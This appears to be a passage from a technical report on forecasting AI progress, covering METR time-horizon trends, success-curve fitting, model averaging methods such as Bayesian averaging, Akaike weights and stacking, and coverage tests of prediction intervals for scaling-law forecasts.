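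The curve that did best benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models in early 2024. The first one came out that September. Epoch also cautions that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing at the time of use over the same months, so reasoning models may not be what caused the change in trend. When a two-piece line is fitted to METR's frontier models, the break usually falls in the spring of 2024, several months before o1-preview.

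The set of candidate curves also limits what the test can show. Epoch constrained the smooth curves to be straight or bend upwards, and none of the eight candidates has a ceiling. Only the two curves made of separate lines could show a slowdown. The test is therefore weak evidence for or against Ge's hypothesis, and in any case a six-month error can't establish what happens years later.

Another break may already have happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data on the company's models, including unreleased ones. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that progress on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3, and warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check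 and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If the speed-up is real and applies to time horizons, a line fitted to models up to October 2025 has had the wrong slope for a year, and its interval would not have accounted for the change.

### How much the success curve matters

The first of METR's two curves, a logistic curve, has a known fault. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Each such failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 3.9 if it predicted 98%. These failures therefore make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

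In a March 2026 note, METR demonstrated the effect on Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some gave the curve thicker tails or capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and others replaced the logistic curve with a more flexible one or a rolling average. Across the reasonable choices, estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other models varied less, because the suite contains more tasks that are too hard for them. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AIs best predicted results on whole families of tasks left out of the fit. METR's figures imply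 that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

These alternatives generally stay inside METR's existing interval, partly because that interval is so wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that it ran from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. Most of the width comes from the choice of tasks. When METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that fall came from a few machine-learning research problems on which the model scored far higher than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the horizon fell simply because a few tasks can have a large effect on the estimate.

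METR's bootstrap treats the length of each task as known, so its interval leaves out errors in those lengths. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When lengths are noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is itself an extrapolation, and METR did not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

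### Equal jumps in the horizon may not be equal

The logistic form also carries a less visible assumption, which is that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed it. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they fitted

log [ p/(1 − p) ] = α − β f(log t)

The constant α is the ability of one AI, while β and the function f are the same for all AIs. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces, and required only that it never decrease.

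The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs, although the longest take people 15 times as long as the shortest. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains that look identical on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions of their curve against METR's shared-slope logistic curve on held-out families of tasks. The second version also allows for differences between tasks of the same length. Both versions had better point estimates than METR's curve on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and changing the curve moved some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

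The fits are nearly the same for the strongest AIs. None of them uses release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that the abilities α from their second version, once rescaled, track METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on the suite better than it measures time. The close match also suggests that the speed-up in 2024 is not a by-product of the flat stretch, because the ability scale does not depend on converting difficulty back into minutes.

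### Which curve matters more depends on the question

The assumed trend doesn't affect estimates of an existing model's capability. The form of the success curve can change the estimate by a factor of about 1.5 for a model near the edge of the task suite, and the choice of tasks can change it by more.

For a forecast six months ahead, the two curves matter about equally. In the made-up case above, a bend too slight to notice in past data changed the six-month forecast by a factor of 1.9 in either direction. METR's measurement of a single recent model is often uncertain by about the same factor.

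The trend is the larger source of structural uncertainty about when AI will be able to do month-long tasks. If horizons double every four months, lowering every horizon by a factor of 1.5 delays the forecast by a little over two months. The unseen bend in the trend either brought the date forward by six months or meant that the forecast never reached month-long tasks. In the Bayesian analysis of February 2026, 80% horizons defined by tasks of average difficulty for their length differed by roughly a factor of ten or more from those defined by tasks drawn at random. Switching between these definitions moved the date for 125-year tasks by about 0.9 years. Switching from the faster trends to the exponential moved it by 1.7 years, and the trajectory that levels off almost never reached 125-year tasks.

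Measurement errors can also change the slope of the trend when they affect some models more than others. If the overestimate grew steadily from nothing to a factor of 1.5 over two years, an apparent doubling time of 4 months would correspond to a true doubling time of about 4.4 months. The change of task suite in January 2026 had a larger effect. It raised the estimates for recent models and lowered those for old ones, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, as METR reported. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. Forecasts that extend these two trends for two years differ by a factor of 2.8.

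A forecast of month-long tasks made with the suite METR used until November 2026 also extends the success curve, because that suite stops at 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between human time and difficulty could turn flat or steep again beyond the tasks tested so far. The horizon would then grow faster or more slowly even if the AI models kept improving at the same pace. At the pace of improvement that now doubles the horizon every four months, going from 30 hours to 160 would take about 10 months if the relation stays straight, 5 if it becomes half as steep and 19 if it becomes twice as steep.

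## Does averaging over rival curves give better intervals?

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can use model averaging, which combines the forecasts of several curves. The resulting interval reflects both the disagreement between the curves and the uncertainty within each, which can make it much more realistic when the curves disagree at the target. But the forecaster still has to decide which curves to include and how much weight to give each, and small runs are often a poor basis for either choice.

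### From a list of curves to one interval

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the functional forms that could plausibly describe the runs.
2. Give each form a prior weight, which is its credibility before anyone looks at the runs.
3. Fit each form separately and work out its forecast distribution at the target scale.
4. Adjust the weights according to how well each form accounts for the runs.
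5. Mix the forecasts. One way is to pick a form at random, with probability equal to its weight, draw a loss from its forecast distribution and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the draws is the averaged 90% interval.

Methods differ mainly in how they adjust the weights. The standard one is Bayesian model averaging, the subject of a tutorial by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), *Bayesian model averaging*. Like Draper, they object to selecting one equation and then treating it as certain. For forms F_k with prior weights π_k, observed losses y and a future loss z, the averaged forecast is

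p(z | y) = Σ w_k p(z | y, F_k)

w_k = π_k m_k / Σ_j π_j m_j

m_k = ∫ p(y | θ, F_k) p(θ | F_k) dθ

The last quantity, m_k, is the marginal likelihood, the probability that form k gives to the observed losses, averaged over all the values its constants θ might have had. A form with many loosely specified constants gets a low m_k because most of those values fit the runs poorly. Bayesian averaging therefore gives more weight to forms that would have predicted the runs in advance. The integral is often hard to compute, which *Bayesian model averaging via mixture model estimation* (2017) gives as one reason few practitioners use the method.

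Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, compare it with methods that avoid the integral. Akaike weights use the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = −2 log(maximum likelihood) + 2 × (number of fitted constants)

w_k = exp(−AIC_k/2) / Σ_j exp(−AIC_j/2)

AIC rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. An additional constant improves a curve's AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. With plenty of data, AIC estimates how well a curve would predict new observations of the same kind as those it was fitted to.

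Stacking rewards the accuracy of the whole mixture. The analyst leaves out each run in turn, refits every form to the remaining runs y_−i, and records the probability density that each form gives to the missing loss. The stacking weights are the ones that maximise

Σ_i log [ Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_−i, F_k) ]

with no weight below zero and a total of 1. A form that fits badly overall can still get a large weight if it does well on runs that the others miss, so a stacking weight isn't the probability that a form is correct. Stacking also needs more data than most ladders contain. Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores were poor estimates of accuracy when there were fewer than about five observations per constant. A broken power law with one break has six constants and would need about 30 runs.

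### Two curves at equal weight

In the four-run example, the pure power law forecast a loss of 1.36 at the target, while the true curve, which has a floor, gives 1.69. Suppose the two forecasts have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05 (round numbers, to keep the arithmetic short) and equal weight. The mean of the mixture is 1.525, and its variance has two parts:

within the forms: ½ (0.02² + 0.05²) = 0.0015

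between the forms: ½ (0.165² + 0.165²) = 0.0272

The total standard deviation is 0.17, and 95% of the variance comes from differences between the forms. Reporting only the power law would give a standard deviation less than an eighth as large.

The mean is far from both curves' forecasts, eight standard deviations above the power law's and more than three below the other's. The mixture has two separate peaks, with only about 0.5% of its probability between 1.42 and 1.57. Reporting it as a mean and a standard deviation hides this. If a developer needs a loss below 1.5 to justify the run, a forecast of 1.525 suggests a narrow miss, but under the mixture the run is equally likely to meet the target comfortably or miss it by a wide margin.

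The interval also depends on how the forecaster summarises the mixture. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 1.80, whereas the middle 90% of the mixture runs from 1.33 to 1.75. Two separate ranges, 1.33 to 1.39 and 1.61 to 1.77, together contain 90% of the probability, and their combined width is little more than half that of the middle 90%.

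If the two curves are equally likely to be right, the averaged 90% interval will contain the result 90% of the time. A forecaster who picks one curve at random and reports its 90% interval will capture the result about 45% of the time. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) cite a similar result, that averaged predictions do better on the logarithmic score than those of a single equation. According to Yao and colleagues, Bayesian averaging is optimal when the true form is among the candidates and the prior is correct.

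### When the runs can settle the weights

Four runs can justify only roughly equal weights. Suppose the losses lie exactly on the curve with a floor, and the analyst knows that run-to-run noise is 2%. AIC is then the sum of the squared residuals divided by 0.02², plus 2 for each constant, ignoring a term that is the same for both curves.

| | Pure power law | Curve with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted constants | 2 | 3 |
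| Misfit, 4 runs | 1.9 | 0 |
| AIC, 4 runs | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Weight, 4 runs | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Misfit, 40 runs | 19.1 | 0 |
| AIC, 40 runs | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Weight, 40 runs | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

With four runs, the power law's misfit almost exactly offsets the penalty for the floor. Ten copies of each run make the misfit ten times as large but leave the penalty unchanged, so nearly all the weight moves to the correct curve, and the averaged forecast rises from 1.52 to 1.69. Extra runs only made the power law's own interval more misleading, but they are very useful for averaging because they make it clear that the power law is the wrong curve.

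Real losses would scatter around the curve, so the weights from four runs would vary a lot. In about two thirds of repeated experiments, the power law's weight would be between 0.14 and 0.72.

Bayesian weights also depend on the prior for the constants. Yao and colleagues point out that making a vague prior ten times wider can cut a curve's weight by a factor of about ten while leaving its fitted constants almost unchanged. Suppose the two curves start with equal weights, and the prior treats the floor as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3. Extending that range to 30 lowers the weight of the curve with a floor from 0.5 to 0.09, and the averaged forecast from 1.525 to 1.39. No floor above 3 could fit the runs, so the forecast changes entirely because of a careless choice of range.

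More runs don't help predict a sharp break well beyond the largest run. The data can't reveal such a break, so Bayesian averaging leaves the curves with and without it at their prior weights. The invented break rate used earlier gives a 26% chance of a break in the next three orders of magnitude. If the forecaster starts with that estimate, it will still be 26% after four thousand runs.

Stacking can't distinguish between the two curves either, because every set of weights gets the same score. Akaike weights penalize the broken curve for its three extra constants, giving it a weight of 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%, however likely the break is. A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, so including the break at this weight would barely widen it.

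### Learning curves and an early failure

According to Lee and colleagues, a team at the University of Freiburg was the first to use Bayesian methods to extrapolate the training of deep neural networks. In a workshop paper, *Extrapolating Learning Curves of Deep Neural Networks* (Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter, 2014), the team recorded 800 learning curves, each tracking one network's accuracy as it trained on a set of small photographs, and chose ten equations whose curves typically rise and then level off.

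They tried Bayesian averaging first, but it often put too much weight on a single imperfect equation. They then switched to a weighted sum:

accuracy at time t = Σ w_k f_k(t) + noise

A sum of curves differs from a mixture of forecasts. With equal weights, a sum of the two loss curves above would predict 1.525, a value to which the mixture gives almost no probability. The advantage of a sum is that it can take shapes that none of the individual equations can. The team sampled the weights and constants together, so uncertainty about the weights also widened the interval.

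The resulting 90% intervals contained only about 30% of the final accuracies, while 59% fell below the interval and 11% above it. (The paper prints these as 0.30%, 0.59% and 0.11%, but they add up to 1, so they are evidently fractions.) Domhan and colleagues explain that many learning curves flatten towards the end, which their prior captured poorly because it favoured rising curves. Averaging can't correct this error because all the candidates share it.

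The forecasts were still useful. *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter, 2015) combined eleven equations and stopped training any network with less than a 5% chance of beating the best one so far. This roughly halved the time needed to find good training settings. Such a rule doesn't need accurate intervals, and it tolerates overestimates especially well because they only let a poor network train for longer. The same error could be more costly for a developer deciding whether to pay for a very large run.

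### A network trained on simulated curves

Lee and colleagues average over far more shapes without computing marginal likelihoods. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves, including simple declines, declines with one to three breaks, and curves that fall, rise and fall again. They gave a neural network the first part of each curve and trained it to assign high probability to the rest. With enough training, such a network approximates the Bayesian average over all the curves in the simulation. Each shape's prior weight is its frequency in the simulation.

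They then tested the network on real curves. In the table, accuracy is the typical error in the logarithm of the predicted value, so an error of 0.03 is about 3%. The calibration error is the average squared gap between an interval's confidence level and the share of outcomes it contains. The last column gives the best calibration error among the other Bayesian methods they tested.

| Test curves | Network's error | Broken law's error | M4's error | Network's calibration error | Best rival's calibration error |
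|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Language (44) | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| Language model collection (192) | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.099 |
| Double descent (16) | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.150 |

The network had the lowest average error on all four sets and the best calibration on three. On the collection of 192 curves, an earlier network designed for learning curves was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.029. M4 did better on some of the simplest language curves, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the more complicated shapes in the simulation hurt the newer network's performance there.

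The network's calibration is better than its rivals', but still poor. Taking the square root of the calibration errors gives typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points between the stated confidence level and the actual share of held-out points inside the interval. Some of this may be noise, especially if the calculation treats each curve separately, because a few held-out points give only a rough estimate of coverage. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't assume that the network's 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes.

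Lee and colleagues also retrained the network with fewer shapes, which is a fairly direct test of averaging. Its error on the language sets was 0.026 or 0.027 when it was trained on only one of two families of falling curve, and 0.015 when it was trained on both. Adding curves with breaks left this error unchanged, and adding rising stretches increased it to 0.019. On the double descent curves, the same two additions reduced the error from 0.071 to 0.051 and then to 0.033. Adding shapes therefore helps when real curves have them, but can otherwise make forecasts worse.

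These tests are easier than a forecast for an unfamiliar kind of curve. The team adjusted the simulation by eye until its curves resembled real ones from various fields. They also left out breaks after the last observation on falling curves, so the network gives almost no weight to the breaks that would most damage a loss forecast.

### Weights set by judgement

Forecasters of AI capability over time often choose the weights themselves. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with a timelines forecast that assigned probability to both exponential and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. The forecasters had largely formed their views before METR published its chart, so they based the weights more on judgement about AI research than on how well either curve fit METR's data.

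A formula would not necessarily have done better. The four trajectories fitted to METR's results in February 2026 had predictive scores within about six points of one another. With the exponential formula for the weights, a six-point gap would give the highest-scoring trajectory about 400 times the weight of the lowest. To correct such overconfidence, Yao and colleagues propose reweighting the observations at random many times, computing the trajectories' weights each time and averaging the results, which keeps the weights further from 0 and 1.

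Averaging over trends also changes what a forecaster can report. In the earlier made-up case, AI reached month-long tasks in 10 months if the trend bent upwards, in 16 months if it stayed straight, and never if it bent downwards. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the forecaster can't give an average date, because AI never reaches such tasks on one of the trends. The forecaster can instead report a 30% chance that AI reaches them within a year and an 80% chance that it does so within a year and a half.

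The median date is 16 months, and it would stay there if the forecaster moved weight from the straight line to the upward trend until the upward trend had a weight of 0.49. At 0.51, the median would jump to 10 months. Uncertainty within each trend would smooth the jump, but publishing only a median can still hide how much it depends on the weights.

### If the true curve is not on the list

The most serious objection to Bayesian averaging is that every curve on the list may be wrong. If so, as data accumulate, the weight concentrates on the single curve closest to the truth by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the averaged interval becomes as narrow as that curve's own.

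Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution centred on 3.4 and eight candidates centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. If 15 observations average 3.4, the odds favour the candidate at 3 over the candidate at 4 by 4.5 to 1. With 200 observations and the same average, the odds are almost 500 million to 1, although neither candidate is right. A weight close to 1 may mean only that a form is "less useless than the rest", as *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) puts it.

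Scaling data can produce the same false certainty. Suppose two curves with equally many constants have typical errors of 2.0% and 1.8% on 240 runs. The second curve's Akaike weight is then larger by a factor of (2.0/1.8)^240, or about 100 billion. This calculation treats all the error as independent noise. If most of the error comes from the curves having the wrong shape, nearby runs repeat the same error, and the 240 runs provide much less evidence than 240 independent runs would.

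Stacking avoids this collapse because it keeps several forms whenever a mixture predicts better than any one of them. In simulations by Yao and colleagues where the true equation was not among the candidates, stacking outperformed Bayesian averaging, which outperformed choosing a single equation. But Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats the original paper's acknowledgement that a weighted mixture of the candidates can't reproduce data generated in some other way. For example, if every candidate forecasts a loss below 1.7 with little uncertainty, no set of weights will give much probability to a loss of 1.9.

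A forecaster can add curves that cover more extreme outcomes, such as one that flattens just beyond the data. But they will have to weight such curves mostly by judgement, and even a long list may not be enough, as Draper's twelve oil scenarios showed.

### Counting similar curves twice

Adding curves that are nearly the same creates another problem. When Yao and colleagues added a second copy of the candidate centred on 4, its combined Bayesian weight doubled relative to the others. More copies made the Bayesian average worse, but in theory they don't change the stacking forecast.

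Lists of scaling laws can easily contain near copies, because some of the equations are special cases of others. Suppose a list has five slightly different curves without a floor, all forecasting 1.36, and one curve with a floor, forecasting 1.69. Weighting all six equally gives a mean forecast of 1.415, compared with 1.525 when the list had just one curve of each kind. The mean falls because the list contains more versions of the same idea, even though the evidence is the same.

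A forecaster can fix this by dividing the prior weight between families first and then between the members of each family. Here the family without a floor would get 0.5, or 0.1 for each of its five curves. Statisticians call similar schemes dilution priors. The forecaster still has to decide which curves belong together, and comparing their forecasts at the target is a better guide than comparing their equations. This is because different-looking equations can give the same forecast, and a single equation can give very different forecasts depending on its constants.

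### Weights from small runs may not hold at the target

Most of the evidence that averaging improves predictions comes from predicting new cases similar to the old ones. Hoeting and colleagues report better predictions in their examples, but even there the gain could be small. In a comment published with their tutorial, Draper examined predictions of body fat from 13 body measurements. A single regression with all 13 gave nominal 90% intervals that contained 86% of new cases. That coverage was better than that of standard methods for selecting a few measurements, but not better than that of averaging. He judged the practical advantage of averaging to be modest on a set of liver disease patients.

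Good weights are harder to choose for a scaling forecast, because the curves may fit equally well at small scale and diverge only at larger scale. Leave-one-out scores mostly test how well a curve predicts a run that lies between other runs. A forecaster can instead fit each curve to the smaller runs and base its weight on how well it predicts the largest ones. Econometricians do something similar with time series, and Epoch's test of eight capability trends produced the kind of scores this would need. These weights reward accurate extrapolation, but they are based on few observations and on extrapolation over short distances.

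### Separate forecasts, larger equations and discrepancy terms

The simplest alternative to averaging is to report each curve's forecast separately. A reader who sees "1.36 if there is no floor, 1.69 if there is one" can tell that the forecasts differ because of the floor, and can apply different weights. But separate forecasts give no overall probability, so a developer deciding whether to fund the run will need weights anyway and may apply them without noticing. Publishing the separate forecasts, the weights and the mixture together takes little extra work and lets readers check how much the answer depends on the weights.

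Yao and colleagues would ideally replace the list of candidate curves with one larger equation that includes them all as special cases. The pure power law, for example, is the curve with a floor when the floor, E, is zero. Averaging these two curves at equal weight is the same as fitting the larger equation with half of the prior probability on E = 0. Few researchers believe that text is perfectly predictable, so a smooth prior for the floor makes more sense. It also allows forecasts between 1.36 and 1.69, which the mixture almost rules out. But a larger equation has more constants to estimate, and with few runs its forecast will depend heavily on the priors for those constants.

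A discrepancy term allows for errors that no listed equation describes. In the best-known version, which Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001, the analyst writes, in simplified form,

observed loss = m(x; θ) + δ(x) + noise

where m is the chosen curve and δ is an unknown smooth function. The analyst gives δ a prior that describes how large it is likely to be and how quickly it can change. Unlike averaging, this doesn't require a list of rivals, and it can put probability above or below all the known curves.

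As Lei and colleagues warned, the runs barely constrain such a correction far beyond the data. The width of the interval at the target therefore comes mainly from the prior. In the four-run example, the pure power law's forecast was too low by 0.218 in log loss. For a 95% interval to reach the true value with many repeated runs, δ would need a standard deviation of about 0.11 at the target, roughly eight times the typical misfit within the data. An analyst looking only at the residuals would have had no reason to choose a number that large. The errors of similar forecasts, measured after developers trained the larger models, would be better evidence.

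## How often do intervals contain held-out larger runs?

A forecaster can test an interval by checking whether the larger run's loss falls inside it. One check is weak evidence, so a coverage test repeats it over many forecasts and compares the share of intervals that contain the observed loss with the nominal coverage. Such tests are still scarce for scaling laws. Much of the evidence comes from synthetic data or from studies that measure a forecast's error without giving an interval.

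### What a coverage test needs

The forecaster has to fix the interval, including the functional form, the runs in the fit and the nominal coverage, before seeing the outcome. In most hold-out tests the larger results already exist, so a researcher could try several curves and report the one that did best. Suppose the intervals from four curves each have a 60% chance of containing any given result, independently across curves and results. A curve chosen in advance then has an 8% chance of containing all five of five results within its intervals, but there is a 28% chance that at least one of the four curves does so.

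A handful of forecasts is weak evidence of high coverage, even if they all succeed. If n independent intervals all contain their held-out runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true coverage is above 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent forecasts, all hits | Coverage is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

We would expect good 90% intervals to get five hits out of five, but intervals that contain only 60% of outcomes could do so too. A larger test can distinguish good intervals from bad ones even with some misses. With 20 independent forecasts, intervals with 90% coverage get at least 16 hits about 96% of the time, while those with 61% coverage do so about 6% of the time.

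Forecasts from the same fit are not independent, because they share its constants and functional form. In the four-run example, the pure power law's forecast was too low by 0.218 in log loss at the target. It would miss ten new runs at that scale for the same reason, so the ten misses would count as one failure. If five forecasts always succeed or fail together, five hits give no more evidence than one hit, which shows only that coverage is above 5%. A convincing test therefore needs many separate fits, preferably to different families of models.

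Coverage must also be judged with width, since an interval from 0 to 10 would contain almost any language model's loss. One common score for a 95% interval adds its width to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, and lower is better. In the four-run example, the pure power law's prediction interval scores about 2. With ten copies of each run, the interval is much narrower but scores about 11 because it misses by more. The correct form's interval, from 1.50 to 1.87, scores 0.37.

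### Synthetic runs, where the truth is known

*Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) tested least-squares intervals on simulated losses that resemble results from Pythia, a set of open language models of different sizes. The nominal 95% intervals had a joint coverage of 61.3% at scales beyond the calibration range. Conformal intervals, which take their width from forecast errors on runs outside the fit, reached 89.7% against a target of 90%. Because the data are synthetic, these figures don't measure how forecasts for real models have performed.

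How to read the 61.3% also depends on what "joint" means. Joint coverage is usually the share of trials in which every held-out point falls inside its interval, so it drops as the number of points grows. Ten independent, correctly calibrated 95% intervals would all contain their points only about 60% of the time. Under this definition, 61.3% can't be read as the hit rate for individual forecasts. If the figure instead pools all the held-out points, it is that hit rate, and the intervals missed almost eight times as often as they should have.

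When the true relation is a straight line and the noise is normal, a least-squares prediction interval has exactly its nominal coverage at any distance, so distance alone can't explain the shortfall. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi attribute the shortfall to assumptions that fail during extrapolation, such as a correct functional form and normal residuals. They also describe the intervals as confidence intervals, which leave out the scatter of single runs. In the earlier example with five runs and a forecast at 10^24 operations, a 95% confidence interval would contain 88% of new runs even if the line were right and the analyst knew the noise level.

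Intervals can also contain the true value less often than they should when the form of the curve is correct. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* generated synthetic data from its own equation, refitted it 200 times and checked how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true constants. For the constants that link size and data to ability, coverage was between 91% and 100%. For one constant that sets a benchmark's difficulty, coverage fell from 90% with 100 model families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200.

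The study suggests that computational complexity may be responsible. A small, fixed bias in the estimates would produce the same pattern, as the wrong curve did in the four-run example, but here the bias would come from the computation. A forecaster can run this kind of check with little compute before using an interval. If the interval fails even when the assumed curve is true, the forecaster has little reason to trust it when the curve is in doubt.

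### Leaderboard scores of larger siblings

The same study tested its 95% prediction intervals on real benchmark scores, and they did much better. The test covered 285 language models from 170 families, scored on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. In the study's equation, each family has its own starting level in four skills, including mathematics and following instructions, and each skill is assumed to change with the logarithms of model size and training data. Individual scores vary around the level predicted from the skills.

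The researchers held out large members of several families, including the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2. For each test family, they refitted the equation without the test model or other models of the same size derived from it. They kept the family's smaller models in the data, and the test models had about four to ten times as many parameters as these. The collection also contained a model with 180 billion parameters, so the test measures extrapolation within a family to sizes that other families had already reached.

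Nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores. The study shows this in a chart but doesn't count the hits, so it doesn't establish whether coverage was 90%, 95% or 99%. There were at most about 130 scores, and correct 95% intervals would miss six or seven of them. A family's starting levels affect all 12 scores of its model, so an unusual family could produce several misses at once.

These intervals get most of their width from the scatter of single scores, since most of the width remained when the researchers fixed the constants and the family's skills at their average values. The fit estimates the scatter from hundreds of models, so the estimate includes any misfit between the equation and those models. An equation with the wrong shape can still give good coverage if its errors on the held-out models are about as large as its errors on the others.

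The researchers call most of the intervals tight. The exceptions were those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about problems set in stories. Scores on these two do not rise cleanly with model size. Although the equation's intervals had good coverage, its forecasts in a separate comparison were off by 7 percentage points on average, while those of a simpler equation based on compute and model family were off by 5.

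### Five larger models in particle physics

Real forecasts can be very accurate over a large range of compute. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in an accelerator. They fitted the Chinchilla form to 136 small runs, the largest of which used 3 × 10^18 operations. They then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times as much compute, and compared the losses with the forecasts.

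| Parameters | Compute (operations) | Measured loss | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10^19 | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10^19 | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10^19 | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10^20 | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10^20 | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% |

The study gives ranges for some of the fitted constants but no prediction intervals for these losses, so it tests the forecasts' accuracy but not interval coverage. A band of 1% on either side of each forecast would have contained all five results, and a band of 0.3% would have contained three. Because all five forecasts come from one fit, even intervals that contained all five results would support a lower minimum coverage than the 55% in the earlier table.

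Percentage errors also look small here because the loss changes slowly. The measured loss fell by only 3.5% from the smallest of the five models to the largest. The largest forecast error is about a fifth of that fall, so the forecasts are good but less exact than the percentage errors make them look.

Compute grew a hundredfold, but training data only tripled, from at most one billion jets in the small runs to three billion in all five large runs. In the fitted equation, the data term makes up about 95% of the loss at three billion jets, so the forecasts mostly depended on extrapolating that term to three times as much data. An error in it would have moved all five forecasts in the same direction.

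The forecasts were accurate even though the data hardly constrained the floor. Uslu and colleagues found that any floor from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well. Raising the floor from 0 to 0.2, while adjusting the data term to keep the curve's height and slope the same near the middle of the data, changes the forecast by only about 0.7% for three billion jets but by about 6% for three trillion. Accurate forecasts at the shorter distance therefore don't rule out floors that give clearly different forecasts further out.

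The larger runs were also trained differently from the small runs used to fit the curve. Their batches were 32 times as large, and they went through the data about 2.8 times, whereas the small runs never repeated a jet. The forecasts held despite both changes, which counts in the curve's favour. However, the researchers measured loss on the training data. Once a run repeats its data, that loss includes jets the model has already seen, so it may be lower than the loss on new ones.

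### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a curve's past forecast errors. Bryant and Liu, whose comparison of functional forms relied on similar hold-out tests, use the following procedure:

1. Sort the runs along the input that the forecast will extend, such as compute.
2. Fit the curve to the lowest 40% of the runs.
3. Forecast every run above that cut and record the error, log(forecast) − log(actual loss).
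4. Move the cut up by 5% and repeat, stopping once it has passed 85%.
5. Sort all the errors, leave 5% out at each end, and apply the remaining range to new forecasts as a 90% interval.

Suppose there are 19 errors, ranging from −0.01 to +0.04, and the new forecast is 1.90. A positive error means that the forecast was too high, so the lower limit is 1.90 × e^(-0.04), or 1.83, and the upper limit is 1.90 × e^(0.01), or 1.92. The interval extends further below the forecast than above it because earlier forecasts tended to be too high. A bootstrap of the same curve would not make this correction.

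If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when sorted with the 19 old ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest and a 1 in 20 chance of being the smallest. It therefore falls between the smallest and largest old errors 90% of the time, whether or not the curve is correct and whatever distribution the errors follow. With fewer than 19 old errors, this kind of 90% interval has no finite limits.

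Bryant and Liu's procedure produces many more errors than that, but it reuses the same runs. On a grid of 400 runs, the ten cuts give about 1,500 errors. These come from only 240 different runs and ten overlapping fits, and each run in the top 15% contributes ten errors. The errors are far from independent, so they give a less precise estimate of the interval's limits than 1,500 separate forecasts would.

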